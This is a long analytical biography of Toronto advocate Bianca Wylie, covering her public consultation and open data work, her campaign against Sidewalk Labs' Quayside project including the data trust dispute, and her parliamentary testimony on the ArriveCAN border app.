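# Bianca Wylie: from public consultation in Toronto to criticism of technology and AI policy

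## Public consultation and open data: Wylie's early career in Toronto

Bianca Wylie is a Toronto writer and open government advocate who worked in technology firms and then ran public consultations for governments. People who follow Canadian AI policy know her mainly for two campaigns. She opposed Sidewalk Toronto, a smart city project that a sister company of Google planned for the city's waterfront, and she later asked Parliament to drop the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, the federal government's AI bill.

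In her twenties, during the dot-com boom, Wylie left her first undergraduate program to start a business that developed educational software. She then moved to an early webcasting platform, where some of her projects dealt with the politics of urban planning and with residents' understanding of city government. She spent the next several years in technology jobs, working in operations, infrastructure, corporate training and product management. The last of those jobs was at Thomson Reuters, according to *Bianca Wylie*, a short biography from the Centre for Free Expression. She completed a degree in political science at York University in 2012, and from about that year until 2016 she worked as a facilitator at Swerhun, a firm that runs consultations.

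### What a consultation facilitator does

In a public consultation, a public body asks people affected by a decision for their views before making it. The facilitator it hires designs and runs the process and reports what people said, but does not decide the outcome. Biographies of Wylie describe this part of her career only as work for "various governments and government agencies" and name no projects. Records of more recent Toronto consultations show what the job involves.

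A public consultation begins with settling what to ask and how much of the decision is still open. In 2025 the City of Toronto asked residents about Rathburn Road, which it planned to resurface in 2027. The city's *Rathburn Consultation Report* (2025) explains that the proposed changes belonged to a cycling plan that council had already approved. Residents could influence the design of their street, but not the plan itself. A facilitator who doesn't make that clear will spend the meeting hearing arguments about a decision that nobody in the room can reopen.

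The next step is choosing whom to invite. For a site at 805 Wellington Street West, the city agency CreateTO mailed information to about 9,000 homes and businesses within roughly 350 metres, and also used an email list, social media and a deputy mayor's newsletter. A radius is easy to defend, but it ignores what people know or stand to lose, so facilitators also convene people by interest. For the redesign of Queen's Park North, the consulting firm Third Party Public held a separate focus group on trees and nature that included consulting arborists. Notice also has to arrive early enough to be useful. On Rathburn Road, the City delivered notices by hand on October 10 for a consultation that ran from October 16 to November 9.

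The facilitator then picks the settings in which people will talk. CreateTO's *Final Summary Community Meeting 805 Wellington St W* (2026) lists one-on-one and small-group conversations, two pop-up events in the neighbourhood and a community meeting on April 15. The mix matters because a public meeting favours people with a free evening and the confidence to speak publicly, but it also makes the results harder to count. When the City of Toronto consulted residents on its own governance in 2019, they could take part through an online survey, in-person sessions, sessions led by community groups, and email or post. The City noted that some people used several of these, so the number of responses did not equal the number of residents who took part.

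A consultation ends with a report. Third Party Public sent participants a draft of its *Summary* (2026) of the trees and nature group before finalizing it, so they could object if the firm had misheard them or played down a disagreement. Such a report then goes to staff, who write recommendations, and to elected members, who decide. In the governance consultation, the City also undertook to publish all the input on its open data portal, where anyone could compare it with the summary.

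Public consultation can resemble other ways of dealing with the public. At an information session, staff explain a plan and answer questions, but nobody has committed to taking the audience's views into account in the decision. An opinion survey collects answers to fixed questions from people who never meet. It can measure how common a view is, but it is poor at revealing objections that its designers did not foresee. In a binding vote, the public makes the decision. Consultations often include surveys. For the City of Toronto's *Public Engagement Review*, a study of how the City consults, staff surveyed 962 members of the public in the summer of 2022 and also ran small-group discussions and interviews. They first asked engagement practitioners and community organizations what the questions should be.

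The weakness of the method is that the body that hires the facilitator also frames the question and makes the final decision, so a consultation can be run properly and still change nothing. Practitioners know this, and Chris Corrigan (2005) remarked in *Making public consultations work*, written after a government policy consultation that had gone well, that expectations for such meetings are sometimes low.

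Wylie has never treated that as a reason to give up consultation. In October 2018 she told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics that she held consultation dear and thought it "central to democracy". Her complaint, recorded in the committee's *Evidence* (2018), was that most people did not know what data is, where theirs goes or who has it. She said she had spent almost a year watching a company consult people who lacked this knowledge over Sidewalk Toronto. On this view, a well-run meeting is not enough if participants cannot judge what they are being asked about. Her volunteer work from 2014 on was largely an attempt to address this lack of knowledge.

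### Open data, open government and civic tech

Open data is data that a public body publishes and that "can be freely used, modified, and shared by anyone for any purpose", according to a common formal definition cited in the magazine Policy Options. A tenants' association and an advertising firm therefore have the same rights to use it.

Toronto adopted open data fairly early. Then-mayor David Miller unveiled the city's open data portal at a web conference in 2009. Toronto Life's *Bring on the Hackers* describes the thinking of the time, which held that a city was a system like a computer program, that its problems were bugs, and that civic-minded programmers would donate their time to fix them. Civic tech, meaning volunteer or non-profit work that uses technology on public problems, grew out of that view. The City of Toronto's *Introduction to open data* gives transit-tracking apps and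 water data for swimmers as examples of what people have built.

Open data is one part of open government, which Kent Aitken (2017), then a fellow at the Public Policy Forum in Ottawa, defined as a commitment to make information about government operations and decisions accessible and to give people chances to take part in decisions that affect them. Open government also includes access to information laws, whistleblower protection and spending disclosure. Aitken described a range of views about it. The most cynical is that it is "openwashing", a brand with little action behind it, and the most hopeful is that it is a new relationship between citizens and the state. He took a middle position, that open government speeds up reforms a country has already begun.

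Open data and open government do not always go together. In *The New Ambiguity of Open Government*, Harlan Yu and David Robinson (2013) traced the phrase "open government" to the 1950s, when it referred to the disclosure of politically sensitive information. By the 2010s governments were also applying it to any release of data in a convenient format, including data with no bearing on accountability. A city can publish good data on bathing water without disclosing how it awards contracts. Canadians did not agree on the term either. In *The Ambiguous Definition of Open Government*, Wootten and Kiss reported on a 2014 survey of parliamentarians, journalists and bloggers. Respondents overall preferred to define open government as access to information and sources, but their definitions tended to follow their own interests.

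### The Open Data Institute Toronto and Civic Tech Toronto

Wylie founded the Open Data Institute Toronto, a volunteer group attached to the Open Data Institute in Britain. *Bianca Wylie*, a biography from the Electronic Privacy Information Center in the United States, dates the group from 2014 to 2019. *Data Literacy projects in Canada* (Argast and Zvyagintseva, 2016), the fullest account from inside the group, traces it to the Canadian Open Data Institute, which launched in 2013 and became the Toronto node in 2014, when the British parent abolished its national branches. The two start dates probably refer to the same organization before and after it changed its name.

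Its early projects were municipal data standards, a framework for requesting data, and a repository for academic research, all for people who already worked with data. By autumn 2015 it had turned to people without that experience. At the Ontario Nonprofit Network's annual conference, it ran a two-part workshop for about 30 people from charities and non-profits, using material Wylie wrote with Andi Argast and Geoff Zakaib of Data for Good Calgary. Zakaib presented a case from Calgary, where volunteers had spent a weekend comparing a distress centre's call records with weather patterns and suicide statistics. The findings helped the centre justify hiring a data analyst. Participants also filled in a worksheet about a data problem of their own, so that they could later approach a group of programmers with a clear request. The organizers had noticed that people with less technical knowledge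 found it hard to press their priorities in a room full of people with more, a problem that a consultation facilitator would recognize.

The group then worked with the Toronto Public Library on an evening class and a hackathon, a weekend event at which teams build prototypes. The class used no computers. People drew a line on chart paper from closed to open data and placed sticky notes along it to show where different kinds of information belonged, which led them to discuss privacy and security. For the hackathon, library staff cleaned and released 36 data sets, though only for that weekend. Participants ranged in age from 12 to 75. The winning project mapped search results by branch, so readers could see which branches held books in a given language and the library could compare that with where speakers of the language lived.

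It is hard to say how much good this did. Argast and Zvyagintseva report lively discussion at the class but acknowledge that they had set no formal measures of success, and one good discussion is not enough to prepare the public to question a data policy. They also argue that, without training, the benefits of open data tend to go to governments, businesses and "technologically privileged" citizens.

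Civic Tech Toronto, which Wylie co-founded, met weekly. In its notices, the group invited designers, programmers, urban planners, government staff, students and anyone else who wanted a more responsive city. At one meeting, a CBC News developer demonstrated a tool that collected figures on the use of homeless shelters and made them available to other programs. According to Civic Tech Toronto, the developer built it after the City declined to provide regular historical data. The tool served open government in the older sense of the term, by getting out a record that the government had not volunteered. The *Organizations* page on civictech.ca nonetheless lists the City of Toronto as a supporter, along with the provincial government, Deloitte and Twitter.

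EPIC and York University's *Bianca Wylie* give 2015 as the year the group began, while FWD50's conference page (2018) and the lecture series CreativeMornings give 2016. The earlier year is more likely because Argast and Zvyagintseva already drew lessons from working with the group in an article they submitted on 26 January 2016.

From 2016 to 2018 Wylie was also an associate at Open North, a Canadian non-profit that advises governments on open data. In those years Open North produced *Making Cities Open by Default*, a study based on interviews with officials, politicians and civil society groups in cities from Edmonton to Buenos Aires. It warned that publishing data does not by itself make the public able to use it, and that officials often need training too. Over the same period Wylie taught in the executive education programme of York's Schulich School of Business. Coursalytics' course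 listing, *Bianca Wylie*, gives the title of her course as "Achieving Open Government Through Accountability, Transparency and Open Data".

### From hope to doubt

Wylie's early hopes for open data were practical. In March 2014, she and K. McDonald gave a talk in Toronto, "Opening up Open Data: Making Data Available to Everyone". Argast and Zvyagintseva cite it for an argument that shaped the institute's projects, that helping people with a specific problem find relevant data is worth more than a general data literacy programme for everyone. On this account, people lacked skills and access, and patient volunteers could help with both.

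By 2018 she saw a problem that training would not solve. Her paper *Open data endgame*, for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank, dealt with what she called human behavioural data, meaning data about what people do, even when it has been anonymized or aggregated. Pamela Robinson and Lisa Ward Mather summarize her reasoning in *Reflections on the Future of Open Data*. Such data has commercial as well as public value, and Canadian consumer protection law had a gap for products made from data. If a government opens behavioural data under those conditions, firms can build products from it and the public has little protection against them. A policy meant to democratize data could then serve "commercialization and outsourcing" instead.

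Others in Wylie's circle had already raised the worry about business. Tony Clement, the federal minister who had overseen open data, once described data as "Canada's new natural resource", and Argast and Zvyagintseva had objected in 2016 to treating it chiefly as an input for economic growth. The Toronto institute had tried to bring more people to the data, but Wylie now proposed that governments decline, out of caution, to publish certain data openly and instead share it with particular parties under set conditions. She did not ask them to slow down where open data was working.

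The drawback is that somebody must decide who gets access, and a government could use that discretion to keep embarrassing records from its critics. The shelter figures are the kind of record at risk, but they also show that the distinction can be workable. A city can publish the number of occupied beds to inform the public about a service without exposing one person's movements between shelters to strangers. A later article in Policy Options made a different criticism. It called the first expectations of open data "unrealistically optimistic" and blamed the poor uptake on governments that had overlooked the research community. That criticism is a reason to make better use of what governments publish, whereas Wylie's is a reason to set rules on what firms may do with it. By 2018 she was pressing for such rules in Toronto.

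## Democratic consent and corporate power: the Sidewalk Toronto dispute

Wylie wanted these rules for Quayside, about 12 acres of former dockland on Toronto's eastern waterfront. Waterfront Toronto, an agency that the federal, provincial and city governments set up to redevelop the lakeshore, opened a competition for the site on 17 March 2017. The agency had previously developed the waterfront in small parcels, but this time it wanted an "innovation and funding partner" to help plan and pay for a low-emission district with new technologies, building materials and business models.

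The winner was Sidewalk Labs, which belonged to Google's parent company, Alphabet. Its chief executive, Dan Doctoroff, was a former deputy mayor of New York. On 2 April 2019, he told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics that the company had received no land or development rights. It would spend US$50 million on a plan, at its own risk, and then submit it to the agency and the three governments. Doctoroff expected to make money by developing a small part of the waterfront, financing infrastructure such as a light rail line, and selling other cities products tried out in Toronto.

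The plan he described called for tall timber buildings, with 40 percent of homes sold or rented below market price. Half of those would be conventional affordable housing and half would be for middle-income residents. Software would manage streets and curbs using traffic data. *The Fight Against Google's Smart City*, Barth's 2018 profile of Wylie, also mentions self-driving vehicles, robotic garbage collection and a digital identity system that each resident would use to access public services, from library cards to health care.

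### From the award to the withdrawal

Waterfront Toronto announced its choice in October 2017, with Prime Minister Justin Trudeau present, but did not publish the contract because it contained "commercially sensitive provisions". Denzil Minnan-Wong, the only elected official on the agency's board, told fellow councillors that he knew enough about the agreement to think they would want to know more.

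The next month Wylie and three other women, all entrepreneurs and activists, founded Tech Reset Canada. The group called itself "pro-growth" and "pro-innovation" and did not oppose smart cities in principle. It wanted a democratic process to decide who could collect and sell data about a city, and favoured building up the public sector's technical expertise. Wylie was setting conditions for the project at this stage, and in January 2018 she asked city council to ensure that its data and data infrastructure belonged to Toronto and its residents.

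By August 2018 she also held a fellowship at the Centre for International Governance Innovation, which published her paper on open data. Later biographies list her as a former senior fellow. The fellowship did not give her a neutral platform, because the centre's founder, former BlackBerry executive Jim Balsillie, was a prominent critic of the project. According to Barth, he called Wylie "a hero". Her best-known piece for the centre on this subject, *Searching for the Smart City's Democratic Future*, warned that companies were seeking influence over urban space and government before most governments had policies to regulate them. Stacey on IoT, a technology newsletter, highlighted its list of five things governments should do to protect democracy when pursuing such projects.

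Relations between Wylie and Sidewalk Labs were bad by May 2018. During a public meeting on 3 May, she complained on Twitter that the company had just delayed the details of its plan again. Micah Lasher, Sidewalk Labs' head of policy and communications, replied that nobody had said so, although a video of the meeting showed otherwise. When she approached him, he told her that her activism was disingenuous and motivated by personal gain. He later defended his words and tone as "appropriate".

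In July 2018, after three prominent resignations, Waterfront Toronto published the original contract and replaced it. The original had given Sidewalk Labs wide latitude as "master developer" and might have extended to the neighbouring 800-acre Port Lands. The new contract returned control to the agency and promised Sidewalk Labs only the 12 acres. Wylie agreed that the agency had got out of a "really bad deal", but thought the public was now more committed to a project it had never chosen.

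That October the company proposed a trust to govern data, and the privacy expert Ann Cavoukian resigned as an adviser because other firms at Quayside might not have to remove identifying details from data when they collected it. In November Wylie helped launch the Toronto Open Smart Cities Forum, a series of public debates. She told The Intercept (2018) that these debates should have "taken place last year". A month later, Laura Bliss wrote a profile in CityLab that called Wylie the Jane Jacobs of the smart cities age, after the writer who had fought expressways in New York and Toronto.

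In February 2019, the Toronto Star published leaked documents about plans for the waterfront well beyond Quayside. Residents formed #BlockSidewalk that month to demand the project's cancellation, and the magazine Briarpatch described Wylie as the group's leader. She had already been moving toward that position the year before, when she wrote "New drum to bang from here on out: no" in a blog post.

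In June, Sidewalk Labs released a draft plan to become lead developer at Quayside and create a special district of 190 acres around it. *Open Letter from Waterfront Toronto Board Chair, Stephen Diamond regarding Quayside* called the larger district premature and stressed that the agency had not co-written the plan. On 31 October, Waterfront Toronto (2019) announced that the company had agreed to keep to Quayside's 12 acres, work with developers that the agency chose in open competition, answer to existing regulators and drop the data trust. The board then voted unanimously to begin a formal evaluation, and by February 2020 the agency supported 144 of the company's 160 remaining initiatives.

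Doctoroff ended the project on 7 May 2020, before the board made its final decision. He cited economic uncertainty and an unsettled property market in the first months of the pandemic.

### Consultation and consent

Wylie's case against the project rests on three premises and a conclusion.

1. Elected governments should decide what happens in public space and to the data that anyone collects there.
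2. At Quayside, a vendor was helping to write the rules it would work under.
3. The public meetings took the project as given, so residents could not use them to refuse it.
4. Attending those meetings therefore did not amount to consent.

A public body that consults people may set their answers aside. But consent means little unless the people concerned can also withhold it, and the argument depends on that assumption.

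People who dislike a website's terms can, at least in theory, avoid the site, but they can't avoid the streets of their own city. If individuals cannot each give or refuse permission, the public has to decide together, which in Canada it does through elected bodies. In a Toronto Star article summarized by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Wylie and David Murakami Wood argued that citizens and governments, not a corporation, should settle questions of privacy. Ken Greenberg took the other side in the same newspaper, pointing to the company's work with privacy experts and its pledge to be open about what it collected. Wylie could have accepted these points without giving up her argument, since a company can have excellent privacy practices and still lack the authority to decide how much surveillance a neighbourhood should have.

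Doctoroff did not dispute that authority. He told MPs that rules for data had to be "subject to a democratic process". Supporters outside the company mostly pointed to the project's benefits. In Toronto Life's *The Sidewalk Wars*, a 2019 essay collection, Jan De Silva of the Toronto Region Board of Trade wrote that Sidewalk Labs would attract and retain tech talent, and Mohamed Lachemi, then president of Ryerson University, argued that a big city needs to take big risks. These arguments do not settle who should decide, but delay also holds back jobs and housing.

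Wylie knew that impatience with government was part of the project's appeal. In a 2019 talk, reSITE's *Bianca Wylie on the Critical Design Process of Democracy in Smart Cities*, she warned that if people did not build up their democracies, the powerful would decide that democracy was not working and find ways around it.

The draft plan gave Wylie good evidence for her concern about who was writing the rules. Besides land, it called for new public administrators, changes to regulations and a new body to govern data. In *Corporations should not be controlling our city-building*, her essay for the Toronto Life collection, Wylie wrote that governments "aren't there to approve corporate design of new governance systems". She thought the project was "happening backwards" because governments are supposed to design the systems themselves, and companies then work within them.

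The company replied that somebody had to start filling what Doctoroff called a "policy vacuum" on urban data in almost every country. He said his proposals were only suggestions, promised to obey whatever Parliament, Ontario or the city enacted, and supported councillor Joe Cressy's effort to have Toronto write its own rules. Charlie Angus, an MP on the committee, quoted an earlier statement that the project might need "substantial forbearances from existing laws and regulations". The company cited the city's six-storey limit on wooden buildings, which it considered out of date.

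That example is fair, but it does not carry over well to data. Developers often ask cities to relax a height limit, and officials have long experience in judging whether a building is safe. Nobody in government had comparable experience with sensors throughout a neighbourhood, so the company's draft was likely to become the starting point for any rules. But Wylie herself had written that most governments had no policy for smart cities, and Frank Baylis, another MP, observed that if regulations had been in place, the company would have had to meet them. Both sides therefore agreed that rules were missing, but disagreed about whether a project could go ahead while governments worked them out. In the company's favour, a concrete proposal probably did more to bring the subject before Toronto's council than years of general warnings would have.

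**Whether participants could say no**

Doctoroff's figures for public participation were impressive. By April 2019 the company had held four large round tables, convened six advisory groups with more than 70 experts, consulted a citizens' panel and had what he called substantive in-person contact with more than 20,000 people. It did this before submitting a plan, earlier than most developers begin.

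In Wylie's account, the most important part of the decision was made before residents were invited to any of those meetings. In the spring of 2017, Waterfront Toronto decided to seek a single partner for land, infrastructure, finance and economic development. Residents could later argue about housing or cameras, but "we have no space to seriously question the original premise of this project", she wrote. The public's poor knowledge of data, which she had raised with MPs in 2018, added to the problem. Another critic, writing for the Centre for Free Expression, called the exercise "consultation theatre".

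Waterfront Toronto had a good reply by 2019. In his June letter, Diamond asked residents under what conditions, "if any", they would want the agency to explore the proposals further, which allowed them to reject the proposals entirely. In October he insisted that the project was "not a done deal" and credited the public with making a real difference. The company had just given up more than nine-tenths of the land in its draft, which supported his claim. Even so, the invitation to reject the proposals came some 20 months after the award. In February 2020 the agency's own panel of digital advisers still worried that discussion of how to govern data was displacing the question of whether anyone should collect it at all.

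Doctoroff also defended the competition, telling MPs that his company had followed the rules and that a senior judge had overseen the process as fairness adviser. MPs replied that Ontario's auditor general had found that the first round lasted only six weeks and that Sidewalk Labs had received more information beforehand than other bidders. The company said the extra material consisted of three one-page maps and a five-page extract on goods transport, and that the full competition took seven months. The fairness adviser found that no bidder had received anything not readily available to the others. If he was right, the competition was fair to the companies that entered it, but Wylie's complaint was about the residents, and his finding does not show whether they wanted a competition of this kind.

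Doctoroff's most important reply was that the company could do nothing without approval from Waterfront Toronto, the city, the province and, where relevant, the federal government. On this view, attendance did not need to count as consent, because voters consent through the people they elect, and those people had not yet decided. The company likewise described its constant contact with officials as planning in consultation with government.

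Wylie agreed that the project needed approvals ("Of course it does," she wrote), but she objected that a vote at the end lets politicians accept or reject a package, not go back and choose a different way to begin. She thought the company's close contact with officials made this worse, since it was asking for lasting access to the public service. She may have made too much of the lobbying. The company had registered about 40 people to lobby the city and province, but Adam Vaughan, a Toronto MP, pointed out that city rules require even a junior draftsperson who visits the buildings department to register.

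The approvals are reassuring only to the extent that officials were free to refuse. Julie Di Lorenzo, who sat on the agency's real estate committee, complained that she had only four business days to review the first agreement in 2017. Angus cited an auditor general's finding that the federal government had urged the board to approve it. Vaughan attributed the pressure to the need to secure money for flood protection nearby, and the company said it knew of no political help behind the scenes. Flood protection was a good reason to hurry, but a board under that pressure is not well placed to refuse. Wylie was right that the meetings could not supply consent. It is less clear whether later votes could have, because the company left before any took place.

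### Two ideas of a data trust

The argument over who writes the rules was most concrete in the dispute about data trusts. A trust is a legal arrangement in which a trustee manages something of value for the benefit of others and has a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to put their interests first. A data trust applies that arrangement to data or to rights over it. The Government of Canada's *Digital Content Governance and Data Trusts* explains that a civic data trust replaces the single trustee with a governance body something like a town council.

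Writing with Sean McDonald for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, Wylie saw some promise in data trusts because they could stop commercial interests from capturing data that public services need. But a trust would need legal force, and citizens would have to help design it. *What exactly is a data trust?*, published by the Toronto innovation hub MaRS, quotes her warning that trusts do not "inherently create good governance" and are only one part of a larger set of laws, policies, standards and rights. An article from the Global Solutions Initiative likewise argues that the people who set up a trust can make it democratic, autocratic or plutocratic.

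Sidewalk Labs proposed its version of a data trust in October 2018. Like Wylie, the company started from the problem that nobody can get meaningful consent from everyone who walks down a street. It invented a category called "urban data", which covered data from streets and parks, from private places open to the public, such as lobbies and shops, and from some private spaces that their occupants do not control. *Data Trust Research*, a set of notes on data trusts, describes how the trust would have worked.

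Anyone who wanted to collect urban data, including Sidewalk Labs, would first have to file an assessment of its benefits and risks with the trust. The trust would quickly approve a device such as a pedestrian counter if it recorded nothing identifiable and its owner made the data public. It would review more closely cameras that captured personal information and requests to keep data private for commercial use. A public register would show where each device was and what it collected. The trust could audit users and remove devices that broke the rules.

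Under this proposal, residents would have learned more about the sensors around them than they do in most cities. But it resembled a licensing office more than the trust Wylie had in mind. It concentrated on who could install a device and who could see the results, with less detail on whose interests the trustees had to serve or how those people could hold the trustees to that duty. The company had also decided for itself what the scheme would cover. A small café could certify its own camera without a substantive review, and the scheme excluded data that people gave to websites or apps.

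McDonald praised Sidewalk Labs for airing its ideas in public but criticized the ideas themselves. He noted that the company did not need exclusive data to profit from Quayside, so making data open by default could protect its position by forcing rivals to publish theirs. He objected that the scheme tied permission to collect data to permission to use it, and argued that a trust should be able to grant one and refuse the other. He also questioned why the company resisted storing the data in Canada, and doubted that the trust would have the money and legal powers to enforce its decisions.

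Doctoroff told MPs that the trust could sit under a government if they preferred, and that he would not bind it in advance to his company's own privacy promises because it was meant to be independent. This position was consistent, but it had led Cavoukian to leave. By October 2019 the company had withdrawn the trust, given up the term "urban data" and agreed to keep personal information in Canada. According to MaRS, critics had objected that the trust lacked proper oversight and could conflict with existing privacy law. MaRS and Waterfront Toronto had written a primer on civic trusts with funding from Sidewalk Labs.

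### What ended the project

Accounts of why the project ended differ. Doctoroff blamed the economy. According to Governing's *Lessons From a Failed Tech Urbanist Dream* (2025), the plan collapsed "under the weight of concerns" about what Google would do with people's data. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs credits Wylie with articulating the worries about democratic governance, but that is a judgment about her influence on the debate and does not explain why the company left. The causes are hard to separate, and scholars have discussed the project's politics and demise together, as Leslie Regan Shade does in *Get Smart?!*, a review of three books on the subject.

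The order of events is evidence against giving the campaign all the credit for the project's end. #BlockSidewalk wanted governments to cancel the project, but they never did. When the company left, the agency had accepted most of the company's remaining proposals and the board had not yet voted, which suggests that the campaign had not persuaded officials.

The campaign may still have helped end the project by making it smaller. Doctoroff had told MPs that the wider waterfront mattered because the agency's goals for housing, transport and sustainability needed scale. Public pressure, press coverage and the agency's own objections then forced the company to give up that scale. By the spring of 2020 it had a much smaller project, on land that an appraiser had valued at about $590 million, with no guarantee of more land and no role as lead developer. A downturn could more easily end a project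 like that. This is an inference, since nobody knows what Alphabet would have done with 190 acres in a pandemic, but it fits the facts better than crediting either the campaign or the downturn alone.

Developers were still interested in the site. Waterfront Toronto opened a new competition in 2021 and in 2022 chose Dream Unlimited and Great Gulf, two property developers whose plans included more than 4,600 homes.

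## Public control of digital services: Digital Public and the ArriveCAN app

The waterfront dispute was about a company's influence over public decisions. Wylie's next large campaign concerned ArriveCAN, a border app that the federal government ran itself. But contractors did most of the development, and Apple and Google distributed the phone versions through their app stores, so Wylie again asked how much control the public had kept.

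By then she was working at Digital Public, a firm that advises on digital governance, the rules for who controls data and software and who is accountable for their use. Its clients, according to CogX's *Keith Porcaro*, are communities, organizations and governments that want to manage and protect their digital assets. Porcaro is a co-founder, as is Sean McDonald, who had written with Wylie about data trusts. York University calls Wylie a co-founder too, while EPIC calls her a partner. She may be both, like McDonald, whom Tech Policy Press' *Sean McDonald* describes as a co-founder and partner. Neither biography of Wylie includes the date she joined, but she was a partner by August 2022.

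### How ArriveCAN worked

From 25 March 2020, Canada required most people entering the country to isolate for 14 days. Border officers took down contact and health details on paper, and officials typed or scanned the forms before sending them to the Public Health Agency of Canada. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada explains in *ArriveCAN* (2024) that the health agency got the information too late to spot risks promptly, and that paper forms made it hard for officers and travellers to keep their distance from each other.

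The Canada Border Services Agency launched ArriveCAN on 29 April 2020 as a website and a phone app. Travellers used it to report contact details, travel history, symptoms and, later, vaccination status. According to Travel Industry Today's *Is it time to 'scrap the app'?*, the government made it mandatory that November and by February 2021 required it at both air and land borders, with heavy fines for people who didn't comply. Mandatory use ended on 1 October 2022.

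In its last year as a health measure, the app also let travellers at some airports complete their customs declaration in advance, after they had submitted the mandatory health information. Public Safety Canada's *Parliamentary Committee Notes* (2022) reported that this cut processing times at airport kiosks by up to half. On 28 June 2022, the border agency released a version that wrongly told more than 10,000 iPhone and iPad users to quarantine for 14 days, although they had submitted everything required.

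Wylie had started looking into the app because a relative without a smartphone was nervous about a trip. In *Why are we still using the ArriveCAN app?*, an August 2022 interview on the podcast The Big Story, she accepted that governments had to experiment early in the pandemic. But she pointed out that the Quarantine Act let officials demand information without requiring travellers to provide it through an app. She also thought the government was using a health emergency to get people used to a new border system that it should have proposed openly.

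### Three proposals to Parliament

Wylie testified before the Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics on 28 November 2022, eight weeks after mandatory use of ArriveCAN ended. She drew on her experience as a software product manager and a facilitator.

She first proposed "mandatory redundancy", which would require the government to provide a staffed non-digital route of equal quality wherever a public service has a digital one, even in an emergency. Some people have no phone or computer, but she was more concerned about those who have one and don't know how to protect themselves when using it. People had told her that they were afraid to travel, or that they had used the app without understanding what they had just done. She also cited a 2020 statement by Canada's federal, provincial and territorial privacy commissioners that pandemic apps must be voluntary to earn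 public trust.

MP Lisa Hepfner asked whether she had worked out the cost. Wylie had not, but said the government could have tripled its spending on ArriveCAN to update or staff kiosks, and that any sum that preserved trust would have been worthwhile. That answer offers little help to a minister weighing kiosks against other health spending. But the extra cost may have been manageable, because a manual route already existed. Figures in the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Investigation into the contracting practices of the Canada Border Services Agency* (2026) imply that officers typed in details for about 14 million of the 60 million travellers recorded between April 2020 and October 2022. Some of those entries must date from before the app became mandatory, and more travellers would have gone to an officer given a free choice. A border official told a House of Commons committee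 in June 2022 that over 99 percent of air travellers and 94 percent of land travellers used ArriveCAN, but they had little choice, so the figures do not show how many preferred it.

This proposal is hard to apply in an emergency in which health officials need travellers' details within hours. Paper had already proved too slow, and the Auditor General's office had found in 2021 that ArriveCAN improved the speed and quality of the information. Travellers could answer the same questions at a kiosk or through an officer, with their answers entered at once, but this would solve only the delay in processing, not the queue or the close contact. A service of equal quality therefore cannot always be as fast. Wylie seems to have accepted this, since she told MPs that some people would need "an inefficient approach" and that government had to find a balance. She also noted that airports need a second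 route for everyone when the internet fails, as it had for a day at Toronto's Pearson airport.

Wylie also wanted the government to stop delivering services through app stores, "full stop". Apple and Google decide how their mobile operating systems develop, and she considered relying on those decisions a serious liability for public services. MP Greg Fergus asked whether this ignored people's growing appetite for convenient services, such as the online system that had delivered emergency income support. She replied that she was not against online services. ArriveCAN already worked in a web browser, and a website designed for phones would give the government more control.

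This change might have saved money on ArriveCAN. The border agency released 177 versions, 136 for phones and tablets and 41 for the web. Wylie's rule would do more harm to services that need phone functions a website cannot use. It would have prohibited COVID Alert, a voluntary federal app that used Bluetooth and a system built into phones by Apple and Google to warn people of possible exposure to the virus. Wylie doubted that the app worked. In an August 2022 article for *Big Tech*, a series from the Montreal think tank IRPP, she and McDonald called for a post-mortem. But one disappointing app is a weak basis for a permanent ban. Leaving the app stores also would not have made ArriveCAN independent of American companies. The Auditor General estimated that Amazon Web Services received $7.9 million for it and Microsoft Canada $3.8 million.

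Her third proposal was an independent public advisory board for ArriveCAN, which still had funding into the following autumn. The board would press for open code, explain where data went and consult communities about changes. The government had a model to copy in COVID Alert, which had an advisory group and public code. Hepfner worried about opening the code of an app that handled sensitive information. Wylie answered that secrecy does not make software secure, and that a government can publish the code without publishing anyone's data.

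A board costs little to run, but it takes time. ArriveCAN had a new release every five days on average, often because emergency orders had changed, and no volunteer board could have examined each one in advance. It could have concentrated on the 25 major releases and reviewed the rest afterwards. Officials could also have ignored its advice, as they can with a public consultation. Even so, a board might have got information out sooner than formal requests did. The Office of the Information Commissioner of Canada's *Canada Border Services Agency (Re), 2026 OIC 46* (2026) confirmed that the agency missed legal deadlines on some requests related to ArriveCAN, although it found no timeliness problem unique to the app.

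### Privacy and the decision to require an app

Fergus also asked Wylie whether she knew that the Public Health Agency had asked the Privacy Commissioner to assess ArriveCAN's safeguards, and that the commissioner had found no major concerns. She did, but the commissioners had also said that such technology should be voluntary. She wanted MPs to "break out of the privacy paradigm" and ask whether this was an appropriate use of technology at all.

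When Fergus called that a political issue, she replied that it was "not a political topic at all". She said the government had never clearly explained what ArriveCAN did for public health, and that officials had been right to defer to the Public Health Agency on disease but wrong to defer to it on technology. Later in the hearing, she told MP René Villemure that the commissioner's work came after the important decisions about whether a system should exist and whether government should build or buy it.

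Fergus had a point about the politics. In Toronto, Wylie had argued that elected governments should decide how technology enters public life, and requiring millions of people to use an app is that kind of decision. She may have meant only that the decision was not partisan. Her answer on the limits of privacy review was better. A privacy commissioner can find that an agency handles information lawfully without deciding whether travellers should have another way to provide it.

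Later findings mostly supported Fergus on the protection of data. The 2026 investigation found no evidence that anyone had used or disclosed ArriveCAN information unlawfully. Thirteen contractors had access to the system that held travellers' information. Six of them did not need to see that information, but none of the six had looked at it. In the case of the false quarantine notices, however, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Privacy Commissioner's Special Report on pandemic-related investigations tabled in Parliament* (2023) found that the border agency had broken the Privacy Act by not taking all reasonable steps to keep its information accurate. The report also judged the mandatory collection of vaccination status from travellers necessary and proportionate overall. That weakens any objection to collecting the information, but Wylie's main objection was to requiring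 people to submit it through an app.

### What the Auditor General found

Auditor General Karen Hogan tabled her report on ArriveCAN on 12 February 2024. Her office announced it under the headline *Glaring disregard for basic management and contracting practices surrounds the government's ArriveCAN application* (2024). She estimated the cost at $59.5 million but could not give an exact figure because the border agency's records were poor. GC Strategies, the largest contractor, accounted for $19.1 million. The firm helped develop the requirements for a later $25 million contract, which it won as the only bidder.

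The audit does not test Wylie's case for a non-digital route or take a position on app stores. Its account of the paper forms shows how badly a poor non-digital route can work. It gives more support to outside oversight, because the border agency had complete user-testing results for only 3 of the 25 major releases. A board that asked for those results would have found the gap, though it might not have caught the June 2022 error. Hogan recommended better controls inside government, not a public board.

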